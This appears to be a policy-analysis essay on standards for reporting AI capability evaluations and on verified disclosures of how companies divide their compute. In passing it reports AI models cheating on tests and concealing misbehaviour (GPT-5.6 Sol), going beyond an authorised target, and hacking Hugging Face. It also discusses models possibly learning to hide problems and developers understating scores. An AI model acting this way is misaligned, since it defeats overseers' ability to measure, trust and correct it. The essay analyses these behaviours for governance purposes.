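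Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would be exempt under the first treatment and covered under the other two. If OpenAI could choose the treatment after seeing the results, it could report 11.3 hours to the regulator and advertise 270 hours. METR's usual rule was already in place, so nobody could choose it to suit the result. A reporting rule should also fix the treatment in advance, and it should require firms to disclose the results under the alternative treatments and the number of attempts affected by the choice.

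A measurement can be unreliable even if the rule for it was fixed in advance. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the report should include both.

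### One benchmark, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company designed for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

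| Astra's reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. At every reasoning setting, its scores on the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness differed by at least 35 points. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

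News outlets soon mixed the two harnesses. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it too had published a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score almost thirteen times as high as Sol's, but on the Standard harness alone it is eight times as high. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of giving Sol similar memory features. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so if both models had these features, Astra's score might be a little over four times as high. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's harness may differ from ARC Prize's.

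ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with its maker's own features. Scores from a common harness alone would understate what customers, including malicious ones, can get from a model, but if each company picked its own harness, the scores would partly measure how hard each had tried. A reporting rule should therefore require two labeled scores, one under common conditions and one under the best conditions the developer can arrange. ARC Prize plans to do this on its own leaderboard.

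### The fields a report needs

A company benefits from a high score when it is advertising a model, but from a low score when it is trying to show that the model isn't dangerous. It can easily get a low score by giving the model no tools, stopping after one attempt and leaving on the safeguards that make it refuse. The report therefore needs to describe the test in enough detail for a reader to notice these choices.

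**Model version and safeguards.** Developers often test an earlier version than the one they release. They may also test with or without safeguards such as refusal training and filters. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. It says that Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't specify in that sentence whether Astra had safeguards, so a reader can't tell from it how much of the improvement comes from the model. A report should specify the safeguard setting for every score, and ideally give results both with and without safeguards.

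**Elicitation, harness and tools.** Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or fine-tuning. The report should list the methods and the time staff spent on them, because a weak result after an afternoon's work shows much less about the model's limits than the same result after six weeks.

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A firm could honestly report either figure, so the report needs to state the number of attempts. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can easily see which attempt worked, as with breaking into a computer. The report also needs to state the limit on tokens or time per attempt, since inference compute can change a model's score.

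The format of the answers can hide a real improvement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o1 and o3 models on virology laboratory problems. The models had to pick a single correct answer to each question, and both scored 59%. When the benchmark's designers later used a harder format, in which a model had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A regulator who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

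**Human baseline.** A score of 44% is hard to interpret unless readers know how experts do on the same test. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemical and biological tests only with earlier Gemini models' results. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. The report should mention such differences too.

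**Contamination check.** A model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers. The developer should report how it searched the training data for the test questions and what it found.

When a test has only a few dozen questions, a ten-point difference between two companies' models could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, includes a private benchmark of 33 questions about bioweapons. If a model scored 60% on a test of that length, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 77%. With 330 questions, it would run from about 55% to 65%.

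A developer can understate a model's score by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest result. Suppose the model's true score is 50%, with a standard error of five points. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest result, it will report about 42% on average, and nothing in the report would look wrong. The rule should therefore require a list of every test the developer ran for the risk in question, including those it abandoned, with a reason for leaving out any result.

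Two existing texts cover most of these fields. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. It scores reports on 28 criteria, giving half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for more detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists what goes in the model report that companies following the Code send to the Commission's AI Office.

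| Field | STREAM | EU model report |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, and how it differs from the released one | Comparison of scores across versions |
| Elicitation effort | List of methods; details for full credit | Description of how the developer elicited the model |
| Harness and tools | Yes, under elicitation | Part of elicitation |
| Attempts and budget | Number of runs; token or time limits for full credit | Resources given to the evaluation teams |
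| Safeguards on or off | Yes, and any attempts to get around them | Comparison of the risk with safeguards and with full elicitation |
| Grading | Detailed criteria for human and automated graders | Description of scoring |
| Human baseline | Yes, or an explanation of its absence | Where applicable |
| Contamination check | No criterion | No separate item |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals or similar | No separate item for scores |
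| Unreported tests | Results under other conditions, or a statement that there were none | All results relevant to systemic risk |

STREAM is more precise about statistics and grading. It also requires developers to state what score would indicate a dangerous capability and whether they chose that score before running the test. Any reporting rule should include this requirement, for the same reason that METR needed a rule on cheating before it tested Sol.

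The EU Code has stronger requirements for raw evidence than STREAM. STREAM requires one example question and answer, which the developer chooses, while the Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples could expose cheating that the developer overlooked, but five are too few to do so reliably. If a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, five samples will include at least one case only 41% of the time, while fifty will do so more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples under the Code, and it should probably do so routinely.

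The Code also sets a minimum standard for the testing itself. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Under STREAM, by contrast, a developer can get full marks for describing its elicitation even if it made little effort.

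### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires much less detail than either text. For smaller frontier developers, the transparency report on a new or substantially modified model covers basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

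The law doesn't further specify what those summaries must contain. "We tested the model for biological risk and found that it did not reach our threshold" might satisfy it, and so might a 200-page document with every field in the table. The law encourages developers to follow industry best practice but doesn't require it. Firm B, the investor-funded company with a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, wouldn't have to publish any test results.

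Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it. They are due every three months, unless the developer gives the Office of Emergency Services another reasonable schedule in writing. If one company reports quarterly and another reports once a year, the office may learn about a risky internal model nine months later from the company that reports annually. Common filing dates would fix this with little extra work.

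New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach to these reports, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. If that office publishes a standard form with the fields above, companies could use the same form in California, and both states would receive comparable results.

The EU Code describes one way to meet the AI Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. Companies may instead show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

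A company following the Code must give the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if it files an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. For each of its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and uses haven't changed or a better model will replace it within a month. It must also list what it changed in each new version of the report and why. A regulator could otherwise mistake a new testing method for a new capability.

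Outside evaluators can make these reports more credible, but only if they control what they publish. METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says the review didn't lead it to change any conclusions. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Under the EU Code, companies would link to available outside reports and evaluators would control publication, within existing confidentiality obligations. Those obligations could bring back the problem METR describes. A rule could protect trade secrets and still forbid companies from vetoing conclusions.

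Evaluators also need proper access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) repeats the Code's list of what they should receive, which includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, past test results, enough time and a compute budget. If one company gives its evaluators three weeks and another gives its evaluators three days, their findings aren't comparable, even if they run the same tests.

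### What companies have published

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests in these reports, two analysts assessed each criterion separately, then settled disagreements with the third author. The team also sent its judgments to the companies for comment.

| Report | Criteria that its fullest test account met at least partly |
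|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Within a single report, OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 criteria, but its account of a set of long questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22. The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.

Reed and colleagues judged each of 23 criteria by the best account in any of the three reports. On that basis, 16 criteria were at least partly met, 8 of them fully, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They contained no example questions and no full account of elicitation, and none specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

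The study is small, and two of its three authors led the writing of STREAM. It covers companies that already published more than most, so the average developer probably did worse. The reports came out before STREAM, SB 53 and the EU duties, so they are a useful baseline, and somebody should grade the same companies' 2026 reports against the same criteria.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, covers more companies and more subjects, including training data and the effects of models on users. In its 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall is hard to interpret, just as a change in benchmark scores would be if the test conditions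 had changed.

Safety frameworks set out what companies promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review from the month before SB 53 took effect, found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. Most also lacked any mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Weak commitments are easy to meet, so a regulator should read each evaluation report together with the company's framework.

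None of these scores measures safety. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives enough detail for readers to see the flaws. A company that gives its model an easy twenty-question quiz and documents everything could outscore one that spent months on a realistic test and published two paragraphs. Graders who see only the published report also can't check whether it is true or complete.

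Counting the problems that each company discloses would be worse, because it would rank the companies with the best monitoring last and give them a reason to look less hard for problems. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared cases of Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to hide them.

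### Naming tests or naming a method

A rule can name the benchmarks that every company must run, or it can describe how to test and let each company choose. Naming benchmarks makes results easier to compare and tests easier to prepare for, but the rule also needs to specify what companies report about each test. All three reports that Reed and colleagues studied included some version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two companies did the reverse.

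Benchmarks can also become too easy. On the Provider Adapter, all of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 were between 96.7% and 99.9%, which leaves almost no room to show that a later model is better. Other benchmarks may contain errors in their questions or answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that suggests this about several biology benchmarks, because models' scores levelled off well below 100%. And once a statute names a test, companies have a strong reason to train for it, or to make sure the model does badly if a high score brings extra duties.

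The EU Code mostly prescribes methods, such as state-of-the-art elicitation. That duty doesn't become outdated, but companies can fulfil it with different tests and won't know until afterwards whether the AI Office considers their methods good enough. The Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests adding safety benchmarks to capability tests when identifying systemic risk, but describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development. That is a reason to be careful about writing any of them into law now.

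The best arrangement is probably for the statute to set the reporting fields and the regulator to choose a few common tests. For each test, the regulator would specify the version, harness, number of attempts and scoring rule, and announce these some months before they apply. Companies would run these tests and add whichever of their own they consider most informative. When the regulator replaced a common test, it could require companies to run both the old and new tests for one round of reports. It could then compare the same models' scores on both tests to see whether a sudden jump came from the models or from the change of test.

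In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Two years seems about right for the list's reporting fields, which change slowly, but too long for the common tests, where a yearly review would be safer. In 2026 alone, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7%.

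The regulator needn't write every method itself. SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks, follows principles that expand on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard. A rule could refer to such a standard, as long as it named a particular edition. Otherwise the evaluators, or the companies that pay them, could change the legal duty by revising the standard.

### Small firms and hazardous details

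A developer that has already run the test can fill in the fields with little effort. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. When they wrote their own examples, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. METR (2025) has published an example safety framework that draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, with headings for model reports and for risks from internal use. A small firm could adapt one document for both the EU and California.

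Running the tests costs much more. ARC Prize tested Astra on both harnesses at six reasoning settings, and the twelve results cost about $359,000. The best results from the two harnesses cost about $45,000 combined. A rule requiring one common condition and one best condition would avoid most of the expense, although a developer may have to try several settings to find the best one.

Some costs, such as paying for a human baseline, arise only once per benchmark. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public for its baseline and paid them $115 per session plus a bonus for each game they completed. One session each would come to about $57,500 before bonuses. If every developer recruited its own group, each would pay that much and their baselines would differ. A regulator that named a common test could pay for one baseline and publish it, which would save small firms money and make reports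 easier to compare.

A recital in the EU Code says that small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply and may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but it doesn't list the exemptions. Exempting small firms from running some tests is easier to justify than exempting them from describing the tests they do run, because a score from any firm is nearly useless without its test conditions. A small firm could reasonably run two tests where a large one runs ten, but it should still state the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on.

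Letting developers stop testing early based on their results would be better still. McCaslin and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test on which a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A developer whose model scored below that level after serious elicitation could skip the more expensive tests for that risk. This would mostly help small firms, since their models are usually weaker, but a large firm with a weak model could use it too. A small firm with a strong model would have to continue testing, and the regulator most needs the information in that case.

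Some details, such as the name of a pathogen or a working way around a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. California lets companies redact their published reports to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but the law doesn't require them to send it to anyone. Under the EU Code, companies send the AI Office the full report, redacted only where national security laws require it, and publish summaries where necessary.

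STREAM offers a third arrangement for places where no regulator receives the full text. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the public report. Reed and colleagues counted a field as complete when a developer had done this.

A reporting rule could combine these ideas by requiring a confidential annex with the same numbered fields as the public report. If a company redacted part of field two, the regulator would find the missing text in field two of the annex. The rule should also list facts that companies can never redact, including the number of attempts, the confidence interval, the scoring rule and whether the safeguards were on. None of these would help anyone build a weapon, and the public can't compare companies' results without them.

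## Reporting how a company's total compute is used

A compute allocation disclosure is a report of how a company divides its total compute among uses such as research, safety work and serving customers. A count of one model's training compute leaves out most of what a large AI company does with its chips, including serving customers and running experiments to find better methods for its next models.

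Interest in such reports grew in autumn 2026, when the heads of several AI companies began to call for slower development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for regulation and a broader slowdown. People in this debate call a deliberate slowdown "pacing", which Lifland (2026) defines in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. Outsiders need to know how a company uses its chips to tell whether it is keeping a promise to slow down.

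Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues that a promise to postpone large training runs would achieve much less, though it might seem easier to check, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay. If a company postponed a run of 10^27 FLOP for a year and its methods became three times as efficient in that time, the run would produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Lifland calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang" and warns that someone could steal them before the run goes ahead. In August the think tank IFP had already described pacing as a shift of resources. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, companies would get incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, new applications or safety work.

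Lifland claims that verified reports on compute are necessary for nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips, though he says his overall confidence is medium. The claim is most obviously true of a cap on research compute, which can't be enforced unless somebody measures how much compute a company uses for research. But the reports would be useful even if nobody slowed down, which matters because President Trump has rejected the idea of new rules. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from January 2026, found that evidence about the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

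### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic made one of these voluntary releases in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

The compute figures come from a single sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety work, and the share was about 12% within the R&D that AI carried out. AI-driven work therefore can't have used much more than half of the R&D compute, because its safety work alone would then have exceeded 6% of the total.

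Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which makes the figures conservative. If 6% of a company's R&D compute mainly served safety, 10% served safety and capability equally, and 84% mainly served capability, Anthropic's method would give a safety share of 6%. Splitting the mixed work in half would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%. Two companies that used their compute in the same way could therefore report safety shares that differ by a factor of nearly three.

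Journalists disagreed about what the figures measured. Soni described them as the share of AI research compute that went to safety work, while Ghaffary and Scripps News reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". If half of a company's compute goes to R&D, 6% of its R&D compute is 3% of its total. Monitoring is also only one kind of safety work. A standard form that stated which work was counted and which total the percentage was taken from would have prevented the confusion.

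Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for these measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research relies more on human expertise. For example, a team that spends a month working out a proof on a whiteboard uses no compute. A regulator therefore shouldn't require a minimum share of compute for safety, which a company could meet by running large, useless experiments.

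Anthropic measures AI's own contribution as a share of work rather than compute, so the result can't be compared with the 6% or the 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By August Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

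Anthropic took the measurements itself, choosing the week, defining the categories and using its own models as the raters. It plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures like these. Outside checks would help, and so would measuring for longer than a week, because a company may divide its compute quite differently within days of finishing a large training run.

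OpenAI published a transparency report in the same week, describing six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News reports that OpenAI called the effort voluntary because no industry-wide disclosure standard exists. The two companies chose different subjects, so readers couldn't use their reports to compare the companies.

### From chip logs to a published report

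Lifland calls a standard version verified compute allocation disclosures, or VCAD. A week after his post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how it could work. The company would log its workloads, convert and classify them, and publish the result, and an outside auditor would verify it.

**Logging.** The company keeps a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry records the chip type, when the workload ran and who was responsible for it. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of workload.

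| Kind of work | Further information in the log |
|---|---|
| R&D | Code and datasets; the AI agent that started the job, if any; other jobs and agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | The model, the amount of text, and whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The model, the amount of text, and which workloads it monitors |

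The log also includes transcripts of what the models read and wrote, except where the company has agreed not to keep them. The company should already have much of the other information in some form, since it needs this to bill customers and divide chips among its teams. Connecting each job to the agent that started it may take more work.

The company converts hours on different chips into a single unit. It then uses a mixture of AI and human judgement to divide the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

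Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. It uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse, and 19% for serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but is listed separately because the company trains on those conversations. The remaining 7% is idle. In a second illustration, the company is pacing, so capabilities R&D takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

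Whether a company counts idle compute in its total affects every other percentage. If the first company left idle compute out, its capabilities share would rise from 64% to 69%. The reports also count an hour on a chip the same whether the chip is working near its peak or mostly waiting for data. They therefore measure how a company divides up its chips, and their figures can't meaningfully be added to a training count in FLOP.

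Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would give the percentages and the conversion ratios, explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps thirty of the projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

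These descriptions would let outsiders check the classification. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged elsewhere, a random sample of thirty projects would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If a fiftieth belonged elsewhere, the chance would be 45% for one report and 91% across four. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

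Two weeks is a short interval compared with the three months between SB 53's summaries of internal risk. Frequent reports would make it easier to notice brief changes in how a company uses its compute, but competitors could also use them to work out roughly when a large training run had begun. A regulator could protect most of that information by keeping the two-week figures confidential and publishing quarterly averages.

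Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties. They expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. But financial disclosures would cover only some developers, because privately held laboratories generally don't have to file them.

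Lifland says an auditor has to verify both that the compute it can see is allocated as the company claims and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. Both checks are needed because an auditor could classify every logged job correctly and still approve a misleading report if the log left out a whole data centre.

Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic version is too open to misreporting to verify a slowdown. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company had strong reasons to mislead, though this figure does not come from an actual audit.

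Whether 6% is good enough depends on the purpose. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a reported capabilities share of 64% could really be anything from 58% to 70%, which is accurate enough to inform the public. Lifland gives a 10% cap on AI R&D compute as an example of pacing. Under that cap, a company that reported 10% might really be using 16%, so regulators would need a more accurate audit or a less demanding cap.

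### Converting different chips to one unit

Large companies use several kinds of chip at once, and newer chips do more work per hour, so reporting total compute requires a common unit. This is usually the H100-equivalent, which measures other chips against one Nvidia H100. The conversion ratios a company chooses can greatly change its reported allocation.

A company might spend 100,000 hours on H100 chips serving customers and 60,000 hours on a newer chip doing research. If one hour on the newer chip counts as 2.5 H100-hours, research comes to 150,000 of 250,000 H100-hours, or 60%. If it counts as 5, research comes to 300,000 of 400,000, or 75%, even though the company has done the same work.

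Both ratios are possible for a real chip, Nvidia's GB200. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts it as 2.53 H100s, based on peak 8-bit speed. But the GB200 can also do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice its 8-bit speed, and the H100 can't. A company that compared the chips using each one's fastest format would get a ratio of about 5. It could also get about 5 by using a speed that manufacturers often advertise, which assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

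The same documentation also gives figures for comparing the two chips by power and price. It lists server power per chip as 1,275 watts for the H100 and 1,833 watts for the GB200, and cites surveys from August 2025 in which an hour cost $1.30 on an H100 and $3.30 on a GB200.

| Basis for comparing a GB200 with an H100 | Ratio | Research share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 1.44 | 46% |
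| Peak 8-bit speed | 2.53 | 60% |
| Rental price | 2.54 | 60% |
| Peak speed in each chip's fastest format | About 5 | 75% |

A company that wanted to look cautious could compare chips by power, while one that wanted to impress investors with its research could use the fastest number format. The rule should therefore fix the ratios between chips in advance and apply them to every company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses a formula that would suit a law. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations (with no skipped multiplications) by the H100's, and uses 16-bit speed for chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. A regulator could calculate a new chip's ratio as soon as the manufacturer published its specifications, before anyone knew what work each company would use it for.

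No single ratio will be right for every workload. Epoch AI counts the H200 and the H100 equally because they have the same peak speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory, and memory often limits chips that are serving customers. The H200 also cost 23% more per hour in the price surveys. A common formula would therefore undercount the work of some chips, and companies that own many of them would notice. A common formula still seems better than letting each company adjust the ratio to suit its workloads, because the regulator would then have to argue over the ratio with each company separately.

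Companies should also have to report the unconverted hours for each chip and each use, at least to the regulator. Anyone with the figures of 100,000 and 60,000 can then redo the calculation when a better ratio is available. If the regulator changes a ratio, it should also recalculate earlier reports. Otherwise a company's research share could appear to jump from 60% to 75% only because the ratio changed.

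### Deciding what improves capabilities

The line between capabilities work and other work is the hardest part of the scheme to define. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps with safety. Their central examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models internally to help with any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

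The definitions set different thresholds for effects on capabilities. Capabilities compute has "any" positive effect, but non-capabilities R&D may have "minimal" side effects, and the safety part of internal model use only has to avoid "significant" ones. Anyone sorting ten thousand jobs needs a single standard. Almost all research on AI models has some effect on capabilities, so a literal reading of "any" would leave the non-capabilities category nearly empty. A threshold of "significant" would put many more projects in that category and cause more arguments.

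Reasonable experts could disagree about all of these projects:

| Project | Reason to count it as capabilities work | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | The model becomes more useful for research | The model becomes easier to control |
| Studying how a model stores facts | The findings may show how to train models more efficiently | The main aim is to detect deception |
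| Writing a harder test of hacking skill | Developers can reuse the tasks for training | Evaluators need the test to measure danger |
| Making a model cheaper to run | The same chips can run more experiments | The model can't do anything new |
| Speeding up a misuse classifier | The company can release stronger models sooner | The classifier itself only blocks harmful requests |

The purpose of a project can mislead. For example, a company might reduce the compute needed to run a model in order to lower the cost of serving customers. But reinforcement learning also consists largely of running a model repeatedly, so halving the compute needed for each attempt would let researchers collect twice as many attempts with the same total. Under Dean and Larsen's main definition, this is capabilities work. The test of hacking skill is harder to classify because its effect depends on whether someone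 later trains on it.

In doubtful cases, the main definition leads a company to overcount capabilities work. Dean and Larsen say the exact boundary isn't that important as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. This is convincing for verifying a slowdown, because a company loses some freedom if the regulator wrongly restricts a safety project, but the slowdown may fail if the regulator wrongly leaves out a project that makes training twice as efficient.

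If compute for capabilities research is capped, counting too much work as capabilities research can harm safety work. A safety team whose work also improves capabilities would have to compete with the company's main research for the same allowance, and might well lose. The safety projects with the most practical value could be cut first, because methods that make models more reliable usually make them more useful too. If a company only has to report its allocation, overcounting does less harm. It makes the published safety share too low, as Anthropic's may be.

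A separate line for mixed work would avoid much of this difficulty. The company in the earlier example would report 84% capabilities, 10% mixed and 6% safety, and each reader could decide how to treat the 10%. A regulator enforcing a cap could count all mixed work toward it, or let companies apply to have particular projects left out. It could also publish its decisions on difficult cases, so that similar projects wouldn't be classed as capabilities work at one company and safety work at another.

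The rule also needs to say when the company classifies a job. The effect of a research project is often unknown until it ends, which is too late for reports due every two weeks. It would make sense to classify a job by what the company could reasonably expect when the job began. If a safety experiment unexpectedly revealed a better training method, the experiment's hours would still count as safety, but all the work to develop the method would count as capabilities.

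### Estimates from outside

Regulators can partly check a reported total without access to the company. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the largest American developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
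| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity the company says it had. Epoch AI converts that power into a number of chips, using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million chips, which is very close to the first result. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 chips from power and 506,000 from spending.

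Anthropic hadn't published a comparable power figure, so Epoch AI's estimate of its capacity relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had. Epoch AI allows for a larger error because the source is a competitor. If Anthropic filed a verified total, nobody would need to rely on a competitor's estimate.

These estimates could expose a very large omission. If OpenAI had reported 800,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, the regulator would have had good reason to ask about missing chips. But if the true figure was 1.74 million, OpenAI could have left out a fifth of its chips and reported 1.4 million, which is well inside the interval. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are even less useful, because the upper end of each interval is at least two and a half times the lower end.

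Outsiders know even less about how companies divide their totals. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D, but that estimate only divides a year's spending in dollars. It can't show whether the R&D was for safety or capabilities.

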